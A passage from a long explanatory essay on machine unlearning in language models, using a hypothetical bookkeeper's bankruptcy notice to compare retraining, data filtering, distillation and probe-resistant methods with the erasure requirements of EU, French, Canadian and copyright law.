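Another problem for Tessling is that recovery tests report averages. If 9 of 60 forgotten facts come back, the method has removed or hidden most of them well, but her bankruptcy could be one of the nine. The tester can ask the model directly for the year of her bankruptcy, and a wrong answer would be mildly reassuring. But it would not show whether the model had lost the date or this particular retraining had failed to bring it out.

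## Methods that try to remove the information itself

The most reliable way to remove a newspaper notice from a model is to train a new model without it, though this is expensive. A document that wasn't in the training data can't have affected the weights, so nobody has to search them for traces of it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe such retraining as a certificate for the person who asked for deletion.

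### The price of retraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and published what a run takes. For $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the number of operations was

$$C=8.32\,PD=8.32\times(6.86\times10^{9})\times(5.5\times10^{11})\approx3.14\times10^{22}.$$

One run takes about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, it costs about 39,000 dollars.

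These are small models. A run with a thousand times as much computation would cost about 39 million dollars at the same efficiency and occupy 10,000 such chips for two months. No developer will spend that on one bookkeeper's request. The developer could collect requests and leave all the documents out of the next model's training data, but Tessling would have to wait. Anyone who had downloaded the old model would also still have it.

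### Retraining only part of a system

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The models vote on each answer. If the Tessling notice is in one shard, only that shard's model needs retraining. The developer also divides each shard into $R$ slices, adds them one at a time during training, and saves the weights before each addition, so retraining can start from the last weights saved before the notice was added.

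In the best case the notice is in the last slice, and the work falls by a factor of

$$S\times\frac{R+1}{2}.$$

Using 20 shards and 50 slices reduces retraining by a factor of up to 510. The average factor is about 30, because a request to delete data from an early slice means repeating nearly all of the shard's training. Averaged over all positions, slicing saves only about a third of that training.

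Even that applies only to a single request. With the same 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Requests that arrive together usually fall in different shards. If $k$ requests fall at random among 20 shards, the average share of shards that need retraining is

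$$1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^k,$$

which is 34% for 8 requests, 60% for 18 and 86% for 39. With 60 requests it reaches 95%, and sharding saves almost nothing.

Splitting the data also makes each model weaker. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on the two simpler datasets, but on ImageNet the share of photos with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee then no longer covers the pretraining data, which is where the notice would be for a language model.

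This arrangement is hard to use for language models. Each of the 20 models would read only a twentieth of the usual text, and all of them would have to run for every token. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can't apply such a method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B.

SISA needs the remaining data and the saved weights. Many methods that need less computation, including plain gradient ascent, use only the finished model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that these two inputs are not always enough to match retraining. Suppose a learning program keeps only the smallest number in its data. It stores 3 whether the data are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 in the first case and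 8 in the second, but a method that uses only the stored 3 and the deletion request cannot distinguish the two cases.

Their proofs cover simple learners such as this one, medians and some linear classifiers. A language model stores far more about its data, so the result doesn't show how large the error would be for Tessling. But it does imply that a model designed to delete things later without access to its training data may have to memorise more of that data.

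### Filtering before training

If a developer knows in advance what a model should not learn, it can remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. This removed about 8% of the pretraining collection. A weaker filter sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%, even in the version that used the most.

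They tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered ones 34 to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

The filtered models also held up well when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 305 million tokens about the subject, over 10,000 steps. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

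Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. On medical text, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Removing small fragments matters because models can learn from them. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

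In one version of the method, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The second would suit Tessling better, because with the first, a model that reads "bankrupt" after her name could still learn to predict the sentences that follow. Either version could keep the rest of a long article about her town in the training data.

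Missed documents matter more when a filter targets a fact about one person than when it targets a whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set. A model trained on the remaining 2% of the literature on viruses may have little usable knowledge of them. But if the filter misses one of two copies of the bankruptcy notice, the model can still learn about the bankruptcy.

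*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that directs what the model learns from labelled text on an unwanted subject into a designated group of weights, which the developer can then remove. Unlabelled text on the subject also changed mainly those weights. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than two data filters caused. However, the developer has to choose the subject before training and can't reserve a group of weights for everyone who might later ask to be forgotten.

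### How durable is filtering?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning to undo. A newer result makes filtering look much more fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then counted how many tokens of medical research articles from PubMed a model needed before its prediction error on such articles fell to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens.

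The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. The unfiltered model in this comparison had trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on PubMed, so some of the filtered model's quick improvement probably came from learning how research articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on particular facts, and knowing the style of research articles isn't enough to answer such questions.

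DETER adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one gradient ascent step on some of the documents that were filtered out. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens it took for the smallest and largest models tested to reach the unfiltered model's error.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
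| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, with almost no change in general prediction error. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

DETER would also be an odd choice for Tessling. It trains the model, in reverse, on the text that the filter removed, so the finished weights depend on her notice. By the retraining standard, that is worse than filtering. DETER makes sense for dangerous knowledge, where the aim is to make a subject hard to learn and it doesn't matter whether the model has seen the documents.

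### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if an unlearning method matched the retrained reference's outputs perfectly. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the reference, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the reference on text in both languages, until hardly any difference remained. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because matching the outputs had left something useful in its weights.

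A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The third model then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability.

In practice there is no reference to copy. The researchers therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the ability and distilled the suppressed model into a fresh one. To save computation, their method UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of random weights:

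$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and gets a little noise added. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old model and makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

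This is among the best evidence that something short of full retraining can remove an ability, since the researchers compared the model's relearning speed with that of a model that never had the ability. But the main tests used models with 100 million parameters and targeted broad skills (Korean, or multiplication and division). On WMDP, with the larger Gemma-2-2B, UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's average MMLU score was 4.88% lower. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

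The student can also learn any information that remains in the suppressed model's outputs. If the text used for distillation includes the Tessling notice, the teacher may have stopped predicting "bankrupt" but still predict words such as "creditors" in the next sentence, and the student would learn to predict them too. To remove a single fact, the developer should also remove the notice from the distillation text, which again requires finding every copy.

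### Training against probes

PARS, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to resist their own probes, works on the existing model. During training, probes at several layers learn to reproduce the forget set from the hidden states, while the model learns to make them fail. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the best probes against that model, training minimises

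$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_p$ is the set of probed layers, and the forget loss is NPO. The minus sign lowers the loss when even the best probes make large errors. In the experiments, this added about two hours to training runs that had taken one or two hours.

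After unlearning with PARS, 13.0% of the model's answers on TOFU still implied the correct one, compared with 26.7% before unlearning and 15.6% for the best rival method. The leakage measure over 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. PARS made word-for-word copying of MUSE's news articles harder to restore. After 75 steps of relearning, the copying score was 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the best rival. But the model could still answer many questions about the articles. Its score on these was already 40.1 before relearning and rose to 45.3 after it, compared with 63.7 originally.

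PARS scored −104.6 on a test of how familiar the forget set is to the model, compared with −1.8 before unlearning and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the rival methods. The researchers count lower scores as better, but, as with MUSE's test for traces of training, such an extreme score can itself reveal that someone tried to remove the text. PARS also trains against only one kind of probe at four layers, so another kind, or the same kind at a different layer, might still succeed.

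### Removing the data does not guarantee silence

Even perfect retraining may not give Tessling what she wants. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. In their example, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain, but the data might still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and the new model could combine what it learned from them into something very like the original. To be safe, the developer might also delete comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, but would then lose much that nobody had asked to remove.

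The image model CommonCanvas shows that the worry is realistic. It was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared personal photographs that showed him.

A model can also infer facts about a person after their records have been removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. If a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model may correctly infer their health.

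The same could happen to Tessling. Suppose one in ten owners of failed bakeries goes bankrupt, and a user mentions that her ovens were auctioned and her flour supplier was never paid. If these details are 20 times as common among owners who went bankrupt as among the others, the odds that she went bankrupt rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. A model that had never seen the notice could reasonably reply that she probably went bankrupt. The reply would not be evidence that unlearning had failed, because the model would give the same reply about anyone with that history. But a prospective client who read it might still decide not to hire her.

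The prompt can also supply the fact outright. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models answered well. A chatbot with a search tool could find the notice in the newspaper's online archive and repeat it, however carefully the developer had cleaned the training data. The filtered models became much worse at using such passages when the researchers added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states on a chosen subject. None of the combinations withstood both further training and a helpful passage at once.

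To keep the bankruptcy out of answers, a developer therefore needs suppression as well as removal. How far the suppression should go is a separate decision. A model that refuses to draw obvious conclusions about failed businesses would be a poor assistant, and Tessling may mind a stranger's guess less than a confident statement with a date.

### What a developer can certify

Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights. Inspecting the weights therefore can't establish which documents a model was trained on. They instead rely on the training algorithm as evidence of removal, so the retraining guarantee holds if the developer has implemented that algorithm correctly.

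They also assume an honest developer. An outside auditor would have to check the data, the code and the records of the run. Repeating the run would not be a simple check, because chance and parallel computation usually make the weights differ each time a large model is trained.

Some approximate methods also come with mathematical guarantees, but these are weaker. Differential privacy limits how much any one document can influence the model. Bogen and colleagues note that some people argue such a model needs no deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because the permitted influence is never zero. If it were, the model could learn nothing from anyone. Other methods estimate a document's influence, subtract it and add noise to hide any influence that remains, but their proofs mostly cover models much simpler than a language model.

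Tests give statistical assurance instead. If the model never reveals the bankruptcy in response to 300 randomly chosen prompts of some type, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such prompts would elicit it. That bound doesn't apply to other types of prompt, to probes or to further training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own attacks, which can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what they found.

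A developer who retrains should still run the tests. The certificate covers only the documents that the developer found and removed, so it remains true even if the developer missed a copy of the notice. If the retrained model can reliably give the year of Tessling's bankruptcy without help from the prompt or a search tool, the remaining data probably contain that date.

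## What the law requires when someone asks for erasure

If Tessling lives in the European Union, she can make her request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The developer must reply, normally within a month. But the EU adopted the regulation in 2016, before anyone sold a large language model, and regulators disagree about whether the duty to erase covers a model's weights or only its training data and outputs.

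### The right and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase a person's data without undue delay on any of six grounds: it no longer needs the data, it used the data unlawfully, the person withdraws the consent it relied on, the person objects and it has no overriding reason to continue using the data, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child.

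Tessling never gave consent, so she would probably object under Article 21, which lets people object to processing based on "legitimate interests". Developers usually justify training on web text this way. The developer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It can argue that training requires a great deal of text, but it would struggle to explain why that must include a bookkeeper's bankruptcy from 2009.

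Article 17 also allows a controller to keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. The newspaper that printed the notice could rely on free expression and probably on archiving. The developer could also invoke free expression, since its users receive information, but the public has little interest in this particular fact.

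The exception for legal obligations has limits. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 155* describes a June 2026 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a Bulgarian police officer. Colleagues had held him for 24 hours as a robbery suspect, and although he was never charged, his employer later cited the arrest when it refused him promotion. The court held that a legal obligation can justify keeping such a record in a personnel file, but only if the national law imposing that obligation is clear, precise and foreseeable in its application. A chatbot developer will rarely have such a law to rely on.

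The GDPR does not define "erasure", so the developer could argue that a model that never mentions the bankruptcy has erased it for legal purposes.

### Delisting instead of deletion

The developer's best precedent closely resembles Tessling's case. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection agency took no action against the newspaper, which had a legal justification for printing the notices, but it told Google to remove the links. The Court of Justice supported this approach in *Google Spain* (2014).

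The court held that a search engine operator is itself a controller and may have to remove a page from the results for a person's name, even if the page stays online and was published lawfully. The person's rights generally outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through that name, though the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life. The court was applying a 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced.

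After such a delisting, the newspaper still has the notice in its archive, and Google still has the page in its index and can show it to someone who searches for the auction without using the name. The EU's highest court thus accepted a change to outputs as an answer to a demand to be forgotten, even though the information remained in the system. In 2019 it ruled that EU law does not require Google to delist a page worldwide. A developer can likewise filter a model's outputs in only some countries, whereas a change to the weights affects every user of that model.

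The precedent has weaknesses, however. Costeja González complained about what people found when they searched Google for his name, and delisting solved that problem. But a language model can use a fact without stating it, for example by marking down a loan application because of an old bankruptcy. Google also kept the page in its index partly because other people had good reasons to find it through other searches. Nobody has a comparable reason to keep a bankruptcy in the weights of a model that will never mention it, except that removing it is expensive.

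### A crossed-out entry that is still legible

A pending case deals more directly with what counts as erasure. In March 2021 a man asked the Diocese of Ghent to delete his data from all its files, including the baptismal register. According to The Pillar's *EU bishops’ conferences await ruling on erasing baptismal entries*, the diocese drew two diagonal lines across his entry and added a note that he had left the Church. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese to comply. The diocese appealed to a court in Brussels, which asked the Court of Justice whether such a note amounts to erasure.

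Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the court, gave her opinion on 1 October 2026. It does not bind the judges, whose ruling could come in late 2026 or early 2027. She accepted that the Church may have legitimate reasons to keep the data, such as preventing a second baptism, and left it to national courts to weigh these against the man's rights. But Europa Press' *La Abogada General de la UE considera que los ciudadanos tienen derecho* reports that if the diocese has to erase the entry, crossing it out is not enough while people can still read it. According to the court's press release, quoted in The Pillar's *EU bishops*, the diocese would have to make the identifying details illegible, but it would not have to remove pages and could keep the record that a baptism took place at a certain time and place.

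A model with an output filter is like the crossed-out entry if someone who gets around the filter can still find out about the bankruptcy. Under Medina's reasoning, the developer would have to break the link between the bankruptcy and Tessling so thoroughly that nobody could easily restore it, but could keep the model and even some traces of the notice. Legibility is harder to judge in a model's weights than in ink on paper, because it depends on which methods of extracting a fact count as reading it.

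### Do the weights hold personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Regulators decide whether someone is identifiable by considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If nobody could identify Tessling from the model by those means, the model would be anonymous with respect to her, and she would have no right to demand changes to it.

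Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Models break text into tokens, which are mostly fragments, and their weights record statistical relations among these fragments. According to the commissioner, nothing in the weights singles out a person as an IP address or a customer number can. Some attacks can extract training text, but the commissioner doubted that they are practical enough to count as means reasonably likely to be used. The paper concluded that storing a model is not processing of personal data, and that people can direct erasure requests at a system's inputs and outputs but not at the model. On this view, Tessling could ask the developer only to delete the notice from its training data and to stop the chatbot from mentioning it.

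The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings national regulators together, took a different view five months later. Ireland's regulator had asked for its opinion because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) first rules out anonymity for models that developers design to give out personal data from their training, such as a model tuned to imitate someone's voice.

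For other models, the board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, which may differ from the original data but still retain the information. The board adds that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. This is a good reply to Hamburg's argument from tokens, since a compressed file doesn't contain a readable name either, but software can recover one from it.

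The board therefore rejects any general answer and sets a test. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, and people who might gain access to the model without permission.

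Because the test applies to each person, a good average is not enough. If an unlearning method hides facts about 60 people and further training brings back the facts about nine of them, the model may fail the test because of those nine.

The test for queries also depends on what a determined user can do. Suppose a model mentions the bankruptcy in one of every 10,000 answers about Tessling. Someone who uses a program to ask 10,000 times will probably see it, but they would have little reason to believe one mention of a bankruptcy among thousands of invented careers. They would have more reason to believe it if the model gave the same date each time it mentioned a bankruptcy.

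The board also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, so an output filter can't by itself show that the model is anonymous. For published weights, the rounding experiments matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored long passages of supposedly forgotten novels by storing the weights at 4 bits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware. It is hard to deny that this is a means reasonably likely to be used. Probes are a less clear case, because a stranger could train one on other people's bankruptcies and apply it to Tessling, but would usually find it easier to search a newspaper archive. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can argue that few people could try these methods, although it must still consider theft and access by its own staff.

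Inaccurate information can also be personal data, and the board mentions data that a model infers statistically. Some unlearning methods replace a true answer with a false one. If a model outputs the false claim that Tessling moved abroad, it still gives out personal data about her, and she could ask the developer to correct it.

The board and Hamburg agree that the GDPR covers a chatbot's statements about Tessling. They disagree about whether it also covers a model that encodes the bankruptcy but doesn't state it. The board accepts that if a developer can show that a model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, even if the training was unlawful. Otherwise, Tessling's rights extend to the weights.

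### Retraining first, filters second

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from France's regulator, the CNIL, starts from the board's opinion and states that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. It describes retraining as the most effective remedy, because retraining removes data from the model itself. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the system's outputs instead, provided it shows that the filter is effective and that users can't circumvent it.

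Whether a remedy is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm disclosure could do, and how much the remedy would cost. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that draws on public sources. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, an insurer's model reveals how much a person received to settle a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Tessling's case lies between these. She isn't a public figure and could lose clients because of the disclosure, but retraining for her would be as expensive as for a politician. She would probably get a filter now and removal from the next model.

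The CNIL allows developers to retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once. The one-month deadline for a reply can be extended by two months for complex or numerous requests. Even three months is too short for a developer that trains a new base model once a year, but it can filter the current model's outputs until the new one is ready. The developer should then supply the new model to its customers, if necessary with a contract that obliges them to use an up-to-date version.

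A filter that nobody can circumvent is a demanding standard, because a blocklist easily misses a nickname or a paraphrase. The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of the people who have complained. If a system isn't meant to give out personal data, software could detect such data in any output and replace names with pseudonyms. Tessling would then not have to be put on a list. If a list is unavoidable, the developer should keep it secure and check whether the gaps it creates in the outputs reveal who is on it.

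Tessling may also have to help prove her case. The CNIL suggests that the developer of a language model ask her for prompts she believes reveal her data, and recommends that the developer also test the model with its own prompts. If the developer cannot confirm or rule out that the model memorised something about her, it should tell her so.

Under the guidance, a developer that can't identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to answer requests. Discarding the data protects privacy in one way, but it also makes retraining, the CNIL's preferred remedy, impossible. Radić and colleagues proved something similar for simple learners. The CNIL warns that its concessions reflect the current state of research and that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse.

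### What OpenAI does with a deletion request

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. Canada's privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion. But people can withdraw consent, and an organisation with neither consent nor another legal basis for keeping their information should delete it.

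OpenAI told the regulators that it can't currently reverse a model's training to delete information, according to the full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The company said that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and that each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one piece of data spreads and can't be isolated. It also said that it keeps no record of which data changed which weights, and that its models don't contain or store copies of the information they learned from.

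The company could remove the information by retraining the model without the data, although at enormous cost. A model can reproduce a passage that no single weight contains, so the information may still be present.

OpenAI instead adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters check prompts and outputs against the list, and the company leaves the same details out of future training runs. It does this only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who asked, and the regulators found that this will often be impossible. This requirement protects other people with the same name from an unnecessary block, but a person whose request fails verification gets neither measure. OpenAI may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by checking whether they have a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not obtain enough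 evidence to judge how well that process works.

Tessling has an unusual name and no Wikipedia page, so she might well succeed. But if the training filter masks her name and keeps the rest of the newspaper notice, the next model could still learn that the owner of a certain bakery in her town went bankrupt in 2009. A user who knew that she had owned the bakery could then infer that the bankruptcy was hers.

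The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people a way to withdraw consent and have their information deleted from the two models' data. They recommended that OpenAI untrain its models so that they no longer use or disclose information the company collected without consent, or demonstrate why this is impossible. In either case, they recommended keeping such information out of new models, defined as models not founded on earlier ones trained on existing data. The definition matters because a model built from an older model's weights could inherit what they encode.

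OpenAI disagreed with the findings but offered changes. It had already built a tool to mask names, telephone numbers and other personal details in text before training a model on it. It could now block single facts about a public figure instead of everything about them. It had also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI made seven further commitments to the regulators, none of which was to untrain a model.

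The four offices drew different conclusions from the same facts. The federal office declared the complaint well-founded and conditionally resolved. Given the technical difficulties, it accepted that people now have an adequate way to request deletion of their information from the models' "outputs and training datasets", a phrase that does not include the weights. It expects OpenAI to keep working on cases where full deletion isn't practical. It also reasoned that retiring the old models had ended the excessive use of personal information to train them.

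Quebec's office also considered the individual rights part of the complaint, which includes deletion, conditionally resolved. But it found the problems with consent and retention unresolved, and recommended that OpenAI explain more clearly to users why it keeps old data, or destroy or anonymise the data once they have served their purpose. British Columbia and Alberta took the strictest position. They found the new measures encouraging but said they do not meet a basic requirement of their laws, because the models are based on scraped data for which OpenAI has not obtained consent and can't obtain it. A blocklist can't fix this, because the objection is to using the data at all.

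Replacing old models with new ones could achieve much of what the regulators asked for. If a developer trains a new model from scratch with every mention of Tessling masked, and retires the old one, the new model meets the retraining standard for her notice. But retiring a model takes it out of service without necessarily destroying it. As long as the developer keeps the weights, they still encode whatever they did before. OpenAI also keeps raw, unfiltered training data, and told the regulators that it locks away datasets it no longer uses for development.

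### Lyrics in the weights, photographs outside them

In November 2025, two courts considered a closely related question in copyright cases within a week of each other. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their parameters contained copies. Given the length and complexity of the lyrics, it ruled out the possibility that ChatGPT had reproduced them by coincidence. The court found it irrelevant that the model represented the lyrics as probabilities, because a copy can exist under copyright law even if people need technical help to perceive it.

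The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be such a copy. But it held that a copy has to contain the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights have never stored Getty's photographs.

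The courts applied different laws to different evidence, so the rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. The Munich court had pages of lyrics that the model had produced, while the London court had no comparable evidence that the model before it could reproduce particular photographs. Whether weights contain a work depends on the model and the work, and a hit song that appears on thousands of websites is much more likely to be memorised than one photograph among billions. Neither ruling was final, since the Munich judgment was open to appeal and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to take the question of infringing copies to the Court of Appeal.

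Copyright would not help Tessling directly, because it protects the wording of the notice, which belongs to the newspaper or its author, and not the fact that she went bankrupt. But the Munich court's reasoning is difficult to reconcile with Hamburg's view of personal data. If a model's parameters contain a song because a simple prompt can produce it, they would seem to contain the fact of a bankruptcy that can be produced the same way. The reasoning is less helpful for a fact that only a probe can find, since the court relied on what the model had written.

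### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the present definition and add an Article 25a on data in which a code replaces someone's name. An AI-related part of the wider package became law earlier, but the changes to the GDPR have not. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament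 had adopted its position.

The privacy group noyb argues that the Council's text would still narrow the definition in practice, because data under a pseudonym would often fall outside the GDPR. In draft guidelines published in July 2026, the EDPB already accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains. This should make little difference to Tessling, because a model that connects the bankruptcy to her full name identifies her to anyone who can ask it a question.

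Another proposed provision, Article 88bis, could affect her more. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* summarises noyb's criticism that it would make the use of personal data for AI generally lawful by presuming that companies have an overriding legitimate interest. Tessling would then find it harder to argue that the developer had trained on the notice unlawfully. She could still object, since the text refers to the existing right to do so, but a developer might cite the presumption when weighing its interests against hers.

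### Objecting before training begins

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, and it has concentrated on what happens before training. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, which included about 180 products and services. The commission expects companies to notify people before training, including people who don't use their services, and to give them a reasonable time to respond. Objecting should be easy, work on every device and take effect before training begins, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026).

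Several of the commission's interventions show that problems can arise even at this stage. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes a chatbot whose opt-out was unavailable to mobile users without a subscription, which may have affected 7.7 million people. The company fixed the fault and promised not to train on data collected in the meantime. Another company had planned to train on everything people had posted since its platform began, but left out material from before 2014 after the commission pointed out that users could not have expected such a use when they posted it. In 2024 the commission went to court over the training of Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. X then agreed to stop using the disputed personal data and to delete the datasets.

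Excluding data before training avoids having to remove it from the weights later. The Data Protection Commission has continued to pursue this approach. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages and reminded people of their right to opt out of training.

An opt-out in account settings works best for data that people gave the company themselves. The developer got the information about Tessling's bankruptcy from a newspaper's website, and she may never have had an account with the developer or the newspaper. Unless she happens to see the developer's notice, she will probably not learn that it trained on her bankruptcy until someone shows her the chatbot's answer.

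## Whether silence honours a demand to forget

The law may require the developer only to filter its chatbot's answers. Tessling might still think the developer had not done what she asked. Whether she would be right depends partly on why she asked, because people want machines to forget for several reasons, and silence serves some far better than others.

### Four aims behind the request

Suppose she wants to avoid exposure. A prospective client asks the chatbot about her, reads about the 2009 bankruptcy and hires another bookkeeper. A working filter prevents this, sometimes better than retraining would. A retrained model could still repeat the bankruptcy from a trade gazette or infer it from other details. A model without the relevant text may also invent a plausible answer, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. It might write that the bakery closed because Tessling had cheated her suppliers.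 A filter that blocked every claim about why the bakery closed would stop this too.

She may care less about who knows than about whether anyone holds the bankruptcy against her. A text filter can't stop a lender's model from using the fact without stating it. She needs the model to disregard the fact as well, and the developer would have to test whether it does.

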